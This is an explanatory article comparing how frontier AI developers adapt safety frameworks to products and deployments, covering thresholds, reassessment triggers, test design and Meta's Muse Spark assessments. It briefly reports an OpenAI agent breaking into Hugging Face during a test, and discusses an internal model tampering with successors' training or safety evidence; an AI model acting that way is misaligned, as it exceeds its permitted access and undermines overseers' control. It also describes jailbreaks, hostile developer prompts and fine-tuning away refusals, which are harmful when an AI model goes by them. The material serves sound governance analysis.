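# How frontier AI developers adapt safety frameworks to products and deployment contexts

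## What a safety framework is, and how models, products and deployments differ

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. "Severe" means harm on the scale of an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack on a power grid or the loss of human control over an AI system. Ordinary faults, such as wrong or offensive answers, mostly fall under other rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta has the Frontier AI Framework.

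A developer usually has one such framework but sells its models in many ways. The same model may answer homework questions in a phone app and rewrite a bank's software, and the framework has to cover both uses.

### From a named risk to a decision

Most frameworks follow roughly the same order of work, starting with naming the risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework, to meet new legal duties. It covers four risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes any single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a higher bar, using "catastrophic risk" to mean the gravest possible harms, such as existential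 threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

Next the developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Each threshold is based on a threat model, which describes how someone could use the AI model to cause harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making a threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

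OpenAI runs a set of evaluations that stand in for the real danger, with scores fixed in advance to indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. Some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it, so OpenAI also uses red-teaming (experts trying to provoke harmful behaviour) and outside evaluations. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability with tools, better prompts or further training. OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because users may later find ways to draw out more.

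When a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which are any measures that lower risk. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (separate models that check requests and answers), monitoring use, limiting access, and protecting the model's files from theft. Anthropic's list for biological and chemical weapons includes classifiers, classifier exemptions for trusted users, and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find a way round the defences).

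Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. To judge it, OpenAI considers how likely and how large the harm would be, allows a safety margin, and withholds the model if the risk is above an acceptable level. If it approves a release, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if one careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and keeps its most demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry. Two companies can therefore follow the same steps and find the same dangerous ability, but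 apply different tests at the end.

Some frameworks omit steps that others include. The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a deployment, and seven address elicitation.

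### A short history, and the versions in force

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to 19 September that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from the four developers already named and from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that most such risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

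Developers often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework, five of them in 2026. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Readers of an older system card, which publicly reports a model's safety tests and safeguards, need to know which version the company was applying at the time.

OpenAI's position is less settled because it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: early evidence about its model Astra, and a July incident in which one of the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test. OpenAI was still relying on version 2 of the framework, dated 15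 April 2025, on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. No successor appears to have come out by early December, so version 2 still applies. OpenAI (2026) also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

METR's December 2025 list includes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Those entries are a year old, and either company may have revised its framework since.

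### One model, three deployments

Strictly, a model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, though people also use the word more loosely. A product is a model plus the standing instructions, tools (such as web search) and filters that the company builds around it. A deployment is a product made available to particular users on particular terms, which include who may sign up, what the company checks about them, how much they may use the product and who monitors that use.

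A hypothetical company offers one model, with identical weights, through three surfaces, or ways of reaching it: a chat app, a coding agent and an API, the programming interface that other firms' software uses to call the model. In this example, somebody wants to break into a hospital's server.

In the chat app, the model can search the web and write text. If its refusal training and the classifier both fail, it might explain a weakness in the server's software, but the intruder would still have to build and run the attack and work out why it failed. The coding agent has a command line and can work for hours on its own, so it could write the attack, run it, read the error message and try again. Over the API, the customer writes the instructions and attaches the tools. The AI company sees the requests but may know little about the person behind them, who could be a customer of its customer.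 A request to probe the hospital's network looks much the same whether it comes from the hospital's security contractor or from an intruder.

The company in the example has to compare its products separately for each harm, because the chat app is not always the safe one. The risk of a cyberattack depends mostly on the tools and time available. For a biological weapon, part of the worry is a novice who lacks expert advice. A chat app can provide that advice, and its public is far larger than a coding tool's and less familiar to the company.

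Developers consider a model's tools and users when they assess its risks. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, it described a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". This dangerous ability depends on both the weights and the tools, so a tester who used Astra only in a plain chat window could miss it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the same models separately for use by staff and by customers. For some kinds of misaligned behaviour, it rates catastrophe from outside use as unlikely compared with internal use. Outside users are far more numerous, but a model working inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety, which a customer's copy has little chance to do.

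Some risks do not depend on the product. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the product's filters or account checks, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for others to run and modify. Security against theft therefore has to match the worst harm someone could do with the model, even if the company plans to sell a low-risk product. OpenAI applies this logic at its Critical level, which requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to deploy the model.

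The frameworks only partly distinguish between models, products and deployments. In the passages that METR collects, Amazon asks whether a "frontier model" has crossed a threshold, while Google DeepMind writes of "models or systems". Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility across models and contexts. NVIDIA takes the most account of deployment, because its risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy.

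A threshold written for "models" leaves room for interpretation. If a model reaches High when it has a command line, does the chat version count as High too? Is a classifier that suffices in the app, where the company controls the instructions, enough on the API, where it does not? Does a new tool require new tests when the weights have not changed? OpenAI partly answers the last question. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it may reassess a model if the way the model is used, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk. More broadly, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes judging at each stage whether the company's combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. "Access" here covers nearly everything that distinguishes one deployment from another.

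In October 2024, Anthropic was already planning access controls that would tailor safeguards to the deployment context and expected users. Its chat app and API would both have the standard safeguards. If a partner wanted them adjusted, Anthropic would first check whether the partner was trustworthy and how valuable its purpose was.

### The company's other rules

A framework is one of several sets of rules that bear on a release, and they are easy to confuse because they overlap.

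A usage policy governs the people who use the product. The update to Anthropic's policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 covers deceptive campaigns, weapons development and unauthorised surveillance, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). It also clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions on its own. Most of the harms involved would fall far short of catastrophe. The policy is still relevant to Anthropic's safety framework, because Anthropic counts quick detection of usage-policy violations among the measures a developer will probably need to argue that its model is safe against misuse.

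A behaviour specification sets out how a model should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is its Constitution. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). The Model Spec is designed to let behaviour vary by application and user. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users steer within both (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). A specification is a statement of aims, and OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully live up to the new text. A developer therefore cannot treat the specification as a safeguard in its safety framework until tests show that the model follows it.

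Product launch checks are the reviews software companies typically run before shipping a feature, covering areas such as privacy, reliability, legal exposure and suitability for children. A launch check covers the particular product, which a framework assessment of the underlying model may not do. A feature can pass all of these checks and still give the model a tool that changes its catastrophic risk.

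Compliance documents are a recent addition. OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic also keeps its responses to particular laws separate from its main policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is a weaker alternative to the policy it supplements.

A developer with one framework, several related sets of rules and a growing range of products must decide what may vary between deployments and what must stay the same. There is good reason to allow variation, because a hospital's security team needs help that a stranger should not get, and a safeguard designed for a coding agent may be pointless in an app that cannot run code. The argument for uniformity is that attackers can choose which deployment to target. If the chat app refuses a request but the API does not,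 anyone who can open an API account can get around the refusal.

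## Which models and updates get a full safety assessment

Before applying its safety framework to a release, a developer has to decide whether the release is new enough to need a full assessment. Developers constantly retrain their models, make smaller and cheaper versions, connect them to tools and open them to more users. A full assessment is slow and expensive because it can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. Under each framework, developers therefore fully assess only some releases and rely on earlier results for the rest.

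Meta and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since METR compiled its list in December 2025. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's Frontier AI Framework on 7 April, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI still uses its April 2025 framework, and Anthropic uses its July 2026 policy. The table compares their triggers, meaning the facts about a release that lead the developer to assess it again.

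| Trigger | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations, or a substantial increase since the last report | None in the Preparedness Framework | None in the current version | None |
| Expected capability | Likely to exceed earlier models, or to match one already found dangerous | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing safeguards report addresses | Significantly more capable than every model already analysed | Any new frontier model |
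| Update to a model | Material rise in dangerous capabilities | Unexpectedly significant rise in capability | Same test as for a new model | Material rise that could undermine the earlier conclusion |
| New tools or input types | Material rise in dangerous capabilities | Existing reports no longer fit | No separate trigger | No separate trigger for tools |
| Wider access | Update to the existing report | Existing reports no longer fit | Next periodic report covers every public model | First external release, with an exception for small private ones |

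### Meta's rules, step by step

Meta first asks whether a model counts as "Frontier AI", meaning a new or substantially modified general-purpose model that Meta is developing for deployment and that meets at least one of two criteria.

Meta's criteria for a full safety assessment include a model's capability relative to other models. A model qualifies if it is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or than the most advanced models, in the areas of chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, or loss of control. It also qualifies if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could, without safeguards, contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

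The other criterion is training compute of at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Meta counts later training as well as the original run, so a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations at first and another 2 × 10^25 in a material update would meet the criterion.

Until April 2026, Meta defined frontier models much more narrowly, as those that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence. A company trailing its rivals could have read that definition as exempting everything it made. The comparison with Meta's own models removes most of that loophole. Meta can apply the compute criterion by counting operations, without predicting what the model will be able to do. However, compute is a crude guide to danger, since a small model trained on well-chosen data can outperform a larger one.

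For a model that qualifies, Meta next decides whether to publish a new preparedness report, its equivalent of a system card. It plans a report for each "closed" release, in which the model is widely available in Meta's products, and for each open-weight release. The framework names these occasions in particular:

- Meta has trained a new model from scratch.
- An update used substantially more compute than the total behind the last version with a report, or the model has crossed a risk threshold.
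- A change has materially increased the model's abilities in one of the dangerous areas. Examples are code execution, software that lets the model act as an agent, and new inputs or outputs such as speech or robot control.

Meta can also publish a report whenever it thinks one is appropriate. It sets no deadline and promises only to publish "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". If it gives users more access to an existing model, for example by releasing the weights of a closed model, it updates the old report.

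Meta applies a lighter rule to what it calls controlled deployments, such as A/B tests, in which a small percentage of a product's users get a model before everyone else. If the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than anything Meta has previously tested or released in this way, Meta does a preliminary assessment first. If that shows materially higher risk than expected, Meta must add sufficient safeguards before the deployment goes ahead. The public learns the results later, in the report that accompanies the full release. The framework sets no maximum for the share of users included, and even one per cent of a service with two billion users is 20 million people.

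Meta presumes that a model with a non-material modification has the same risk rating as the underlying model, and it applies safeguards at least equivalent to the original ones. This rule covers light fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), added tools and changes to the software around the model. Adding tools requires a new report only if the change is "material", and Meta gives no numerical threshold for that.

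### What the other developers compare a release with

OpenAI looks for risks that its existing reports do not address. Its Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks are not already dealt with in a Safeguards Report, an internal document on the planned protections and how well they work. OpenAI gives four examples:

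- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only staff will use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features, if the old reports no longer fit
- an incremental update or distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) whose capability rises unexpectedly.

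The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases. Every covered model goes through automated tests, but the group chooses whether to ask for slower work such as expert red-teaming, so a covered model may get a fairly quick assessment.

Unlike the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its companion document for legal duties, uses compute thresholds set in law to define its scope. Under the companion document, OpenAI can choose to run "light touch evaluations" when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. The results help it decide whether the model needs more safeguards or an updated report.

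Every six months, OpenAI must consider whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can decide against an update if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. The exception for an upcoming release makes sense if the new model will replace the old one, but less sense if customers will keep using both.

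Google does a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. After each later round of training, it checks whether the new version has materially changed, considering its size, input types, origins and scores on general tests. Google may also run shorter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It does another full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

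Google treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. It compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small updates don't reset the baseline.

Google may skip the full assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable. In 2026, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Although this release was also limited, OpenAI published a system card for it before the models became widely available.

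Anthropic's policy is to assess models mainly on a schedule, with a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all the models publicly available on a given date. The company analyses a public model sooner only if that model is significantly more capable than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed publicly. The system cards that accompany new models are separate from these reports.

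A Risk Report's coverage can end up to 30 days before publication, so a modest update released just after that date could wait almost seven months to appear in a report. But classifying a public model as a minor update cannot keep it out of the process indefinitely.

Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with efficiency gains, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The current policy has no numerical trigger.

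### Three releases under the rules of Meta and OpenAI

A hypothetical developer has trained a flagship model using 3 × 10^26 operations and rated it High for cybersecurity. The developer now wants to release a coding variant, a smaller distilled model, and the original model with new tools. Meta and OpenAI define High differently, but this comparison covers only what happens after a model is rated High.

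For the coding variant, the developer trains the flagship further on programming tasks, using two per cent more compute. Under Meta's rules, this is neither a new model trained from scratch nor a substantial increase in compute, so Meta publishes a new report only if the extra training has materially improved the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Otherwise, the variant inherits the High rating and the flagship's safeguards.

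OpenAI's own presumption for models that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from an earlier one applies only if the earlier model was below the High threshold. This variant does not qualify, so OpenAI's general rule applies. Because the flagship's Safeguards Report already addresses the risks of a High model, the variant probably needs a full assessment only if it might reach the next threshold, Critical, or if the existing safeguards no longer suit it.

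The two companies could therefore treat the same improvement differently. If the variant becomes much better at hacking but stays well short of Critical, Meta's rules call for a new report. OpenAI could conclude that its existing report is enough, especially since it would have expected a coding variant to improve at coding.

The distilled model performs slightly worse than the flagship, and its own training takes only 5 × 10^24 operations, far below Meta's compute threshold. It might also fall outside the capability criterion, because it is neither more capable than Meta's existing models nor equal to the flagship. If the flagship is the only model that Meta has found dangerous, the smaller one could fall outside the definition of Frontier AI even though it can still do serious harm. Meta could avoid this by treating distillation as a modification of the flagship, which would give the smaller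 model the same High rating, but the text leaves the question open.

OpenAI would ask whether the smaller model has a plausible chance of being High, and it almost certainly does. If the company planned to offer the model with the flagship's safeguards, the old report might cover it. If the company planned to drop some of those safeguards to save money, it would need a new assessment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model, Sol, and two smaller, cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and adapted the safeguards to each model. It also described Terra as competitive with its earlier GPT-5.5 at half the cost, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*. A small model can be about as capable as a large one from the previous generation, so size alone is a poor reason to skip an assessment.

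The last release has the flagship's original weights, but the developer has added a command line and software that lets the model work for hours without supervision. Meta lists both kinds of addition among the changes that can require a new report. OpenAI considers whether the old reports still apply, which depends on how it ran the original tests. Its framework calls for testing with the best agent software available at the time. If OpenAI had already tested the flagship with a command line, the old results might cover the new product. Meta would have originally tested the model with the tools planned for the original deployment, so the additions are more likely to go beyond what it tested.

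On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released Dots, always-on agents that run on its existing GPT-6 Astra model, and described them in an appendix to Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026). An appendix keeps the information on a model in one place, but it can make a major new product look like a minor revision, particularly to readers who saw only the original card.

Google's rules are the least clear about added tools, because its check for material change normally follows a round of training, and adding tools involves none. Google tries to test each model with the kinds of tools people are likely to build around it. How well those tests cover a later product depends largely on whether the testers correctly guessed which tools it would use.

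### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two disputes in 2025 showed how much can depend on the labels "frontier" and "experimental". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. When OpenAI added it to ChatGPT a month later, the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that it introduced no new input types or ways of interacting and was less intelligent than o3. OpenAI also promised to publish its internal safety results more often.

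Heidecke's argument is close to the logic of the current Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI issued the day after GPT-4.1 came out. If a stronger model has already been tested, a weaker one is unlikely to cross a new threshold. But people outside the company could not check this for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI published no system card for it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to publish its capability and safeguards reports with each new model launch. In the framework itself, however, OpenAI promises information only for "major deployments", a term it does not define, so it could still release a model like GPT-4.1 without a system card and keep that promise.

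Google's dispute was mainly about timing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Some AI policy researchers then criticised the card for lacking detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google DeepMind told Time that it was keeping them.

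Version 3.1 of Google's framework would make it hard for the company to postpone the assessment itself on the same grounds. It requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. The exception is for small private releases, but anyone could try the experimental Gemini. However, the framework does not say when Google must publish a model card, so it would not have prevented the delay that people complained about. New laws now also impose reporting duties.

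### How small changes add up

Developers have good reason to let most updates inherit an earlier rating. Full assessments require the same specialists, and a company that repeats them too often may do them badly. Anthropic had this problem under its earlier policy of reassessing models after three months of improvements. Frequent evaluations left teams less time for more comprehensive testing and better methods, so in October 2024 the company doubled the interval to six months.

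Many small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a new assessment. Suppose each update raises a model's score on a hacking test by four per cent, and the developer counts only a ten per cent rise as material. If it compares each version with the previous one, no update will trigger an assessment, though after ten updates the score will be 48 per cent higher. If it instead compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, it will catch the change at the third update.

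Google's rule makes that comparison explicitly, but it could still miss a narrow improvement. The initial check draws partly on general tests, and a model can get better at one dangerous task without its overall score changing much. Meta measures compute against the last version with a published report. For capability, it refers only to the "underlying model", which after several updates could mean either the original or the most recent version. OpenAI compares a changed deployment with its existing reports, which would work well if someone regularly checked whether those reports still applied.

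A dangerous variant that inherits a low rating may be released with too few safeguards, whereas a harmless variant that inherits a High rating only subjects some customers to safeguards they did not need. A developer should therefore be quicker to assume that a High rating carries over than a low one. OpenAI does the opposite, because its presumption that fine-tuned and distilled models inherit a rating covers only those derived from models below High. The company sets the presumption aside when it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly, but it may not discover such a rise without testing. The problem is smaller now that OpenAI rates even its cheaper models as High.

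An inherited safeguard may also work less well on a modified model than on the original. Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Meta's promise of "at least equivalent" safeguards would be stronger if it also required a quick test of those safeguards on each modified version.

All of these rules depend to some extent on the developer predicting a model's abilities before testing them properly. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. According to Constantin, OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for every model at least as capable as Sol. Staff still have to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol, but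 they no longer have to predict whether it could break out of a test.

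## How the planned deployment changes the tests and the risk rating

A developer that has decided to assess a release must also choose how to set up the model for testing. A model on its own, a model with access to a command line, and a model retrained by a hostile expert can get very different scores on the same hacking exercise. The relevant score depends on what people will be able to do with the model after release.

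The reasons safeguards differ between releases, according to the industry association Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), include the deployment context, the abilities of likely attackers, technical limits, the developer's resources and its target level of residual risk. In the Forum's account, developers consider the deployment context after the capability tests, when they judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Meta also considers it during those tests, so the planned deployment affects how hard its testers push the model and therefore the rating the model gets before anyone adds safeguards.

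### Meta's five deployment types

Meta distinguishes five ways of giving people access to a model. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training, and scaffolding is software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry after a failure.

| Deployment type | Who can use the model | Attacker Meta assumes | How Meta draws out hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Meta's staff | Not listed separately | Tests the base model |
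| Limited deployment | A few vetted and trusted outsiders | Not listed separately | No separate rule |
| Controlled deployment | A small percentage of a product's users, before wide release | Not listed separately | No separate rule |
| Closed release | The public, through Meta's products but without the weights | Someone with API-level access and the best current jailbreaks | Adds tools and scaffolding |
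| Open release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Someone who can also retrain the model | Adds further training |

The assumed attacker depends on what users can do to the model, not on how many users there are. An API that lets customers fine-tune a model is still a closed release, because Meta keeps the weights. But Meta tests it like an open release, because customers who can fine-tune the model may be able to train away its refusals.

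Meta has no separate testing rule for limited and controlled deployments. People in an A/B test use the model through an app, so it would be natural to test the model with tools and scaffolding. For a vetted partner, the right test would depend on whether the partner can fine-tune the model.

Meta expects cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes to come mainly from people misusing a released model. But it thinks loss of control could be about as likely with any type of deployment, including an internal one.

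### How testers draw out a model's abilities

Meta typically tests for dangerous abilities before adding safeguards, and it may train a "helpful-only" version of the model that does not refuse requests. Otherwise a tester could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. When Meta tests a model as an agent, it gives the model scaffolding suited to the task and lets it run until it reaches its context limit or stops improving. Testers then read the transcripts for failures that an attacker could easily fix.

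If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights or offering fine-tuning, it also trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. This test would reveal little about the risks of a chat app whose users cannot retrain the model.

For internal use, Meta assesses hacking ability on the "base model". It does not define the term, but presumably means the model without tools or training beyond what the test needs, since its other tests add both. This is the lightest test, although staff have the fullest access and some can attach tools or retrain the model. If staff are trustworthy, a light test makes sense for the risk of misuse, but less so for the risk of theft. Meta partly accounts for theft in chemistry and biology, where its definition of critical risk includes stolen weights, internal use and the model acting on its own.

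### The cybersecurity rule

Meta begins with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system or solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. The simple exercises have one target and few defences, and can be solved in a few steps. The model gets no hints about the intermediate steps.

The score is pass@10, the probability that the model solves an exercise at least once in ten independent attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, then:

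pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

If a test allows ten attempts, a 13 per cent chance of success on each is enough for a score of 75 per cent. Allowing ten attempts is realistic because an attacker can usually try again and needs to succeed only once.

As attempts are added, average scores rise more slowly than the formula suggests, because some exercises are much harder than others. On Cybench, a public set of 40 exercises, Muse Spark scored 65.4 per cent with one attempt and 79.0 per cent with ten, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026). If every exercise had been equally hard for the model, ten attempts would have raised its score to almost 100 per cent.

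Meta's rule has three steps:

1. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category of simple exercise, such as cryptography or web security, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" for that deployment and does not require harder tests.
2. If the model scores 75 per cent or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and blocks the deployment.
3. Meta then runs harder, more realistic tests to settle the rating.

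One sentence in the published rule reverses this. Read literally, it would require the harder tests for models that score below the threshold and exempt the models best at hacking. The surrounding sentences contradict it, and so does Meta's practice. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), clearing the simple exercises triggers the harder tests. The sentence is almost certainly a drafting error, but it comes first in the list of steps that an outsider would use to check whether Meta had followed its rule.

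The harder tests cover two kinds of attack. In the first, the model has to break into a network from outside, move between several machines and reach its goal despite standard defences. Meta's example of "high" risk is a model that completes at least one such attack on a realistic corporate network within ten attempts and without setting off an alarm. In the second, the model has to find and exploit flaws in real software. Meta's example here is working code that exploits a flaw in a popular program, where the flaw could cause widespread casualties or major financial loss.

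Meta handles large-scale fraud separately. Experts work out what most limits today's scammers, and Meta tests whether the model could remove that obstacle.

The 75 per cent threshold no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97.0 per cent on Cybench with ten attempts in July 2026, and Meta notes that other leading models have also scored close to the maximum. For models this capable, the planned deployment matters mainly for the harder tests and the choice of safeguards. Smaller models can still receive different ratings for different deployments based on the simple exercises.

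### One model with two ratings

In a hypothetical example, a company that follows Meta's rule tests three versions of a mid-sized model and records the score in the model's best category.

| Version tested | Best category, pass@10 | Planned deployment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62% | Internal use | Moderate or lower |
| With tools and scaffolding | 74% | App, or API without fine-tuning | Moderate or lower |
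| After further training | 81% | Open release, or API with fine-tuning | Provisionally high, and blocked |

The company can use the model internally and sell it through an ordinary API without more cyber capability tests. It has to run the harder tests before publishing the weights or offering fine-tuning. If the retrained model does badly on them, the open release is also rated "moderate or lower". If the model breaks into a realistic corporate network undetected, the open release is rated "high", and the company needs safeguards that still work after an attacker has retrained the model.

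The ratings can reasonably differ, because an ordinary API customer cannot do the training that raised the score from 74 to 81 per cent. However, the API result is less certain than it looks, because some of Cybench's categories are tiny. Meta lists four forensics exercises and two on taking control of a running program. In a category of four, reliably solving one more exercise adds 25 percentage points. Meta's published rule has no margin for error, so a model could fall just below the threshold by luck or because the testers used slightly weak scaffolding.

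Security is another weak point. Meta applies baseline security to every frontier model it releases, but for models rated "moderate or lower", any further measures can depend on the deployment strategy. Meta might therefore give its API-only model little protection beyond the baseline, although anyone who stole the weights could produce the 81 per cent version.

Meta's wording also leaves some doubt about whether one model can have two ratings. Under the cyber rule, a rating applies to a "given deployment scenario". Under the general definition, a model is "moderate or lower" only if it could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe "across plausible deployment and development scenarios". Meta sometimes publishes model weights, so an open release is plausible, and the general definition could make the invented model provisionally high in every deployment scenario.

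### Muse Spark in an app, a chat window and an API

Meta applied its rules to three versions of Muse Spark in 2026, each deployed differently. In April it released the original model in its Meta AI assistant, without an API. Meta did not test what would happen if an attacker retrained the model, because users had no access to the weights.

The model's Cybench score was high enough to require the harder tests. It reproduced 43.5 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, a test based on real open-source software, but completed none of ten attacks across several machines. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that in those attacks the model was competent at early reconnaissance and sometimes broke in, but could not combine the steps into a complete operation. Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate.

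Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk without safeguards as "high". Its assessment focused on known weapons, which it considered most relevant to an app. Meta postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help skilled groups develop new biological weapons until a future deployment called for one.

In June, Meta added Muse Spark Contemplating, which uses several agents and more computation to reason about hard problems. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers only tests suited to use in a chat window. Meta did not repeat the agentic hacking tests, partly because users could not connect the model to tools on their own computers. Meta had also given the April model such tools during testing, as a precaution, and still found that the cyber risk was not high.

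Meta's other argument was weaker. It judged that Contemplating would not be much better at hacking than ordinary Muse Spark with tools if both used the same number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). But Contemplating uses substantially more computation than Muse Spark, and Meta had found in April that hacking scores rose with the number of tokens allowed, so a comparison at equal token counts leaves out much of what had changed. The lack of tools is better evidence of low risk, although a patient user could still copy commands and error messages by hand.

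Meta also relied on the chat-only deployment to rule out scenarios in which the model speeds up AI research or undermines monitoring. That conclusion would not apply if staff used the same model with tools.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, in both the Meta AI app and an API. It based its assessment on the API, which gives users the most control, and treated the result as an upper limit on the risk from its other products. This is a practical way to cover many products with one assessment, provided that none of the others has a tool or an audience that makes it riskier than the API.

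The API also created a new route for attacks, because customers can write a developer prompt, the standing instructions for how the model should behave in their application. Meta tested this route with 80 requests for help with offensive hacking. Without a jailbreak, none succeeded. With hostile developer prompts, 5.7 per cent succeeded against the model alone, and 2.8 per cent succeeded when the API's other safeguards were in place.

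This time Meta could not rule out "high" cyber risk before safeguards. The new model completed one of the ten network attacks, once in 20 attempts, and reproduced 59.0 per cent of the CyberGym flaws. Meta rated the risk "high" as a precaution and concluded that its safeguards reduced it to "moderate or lower". Both the model and the deployment had changed since April, so the new rating does not show how much difference the API made by itself.

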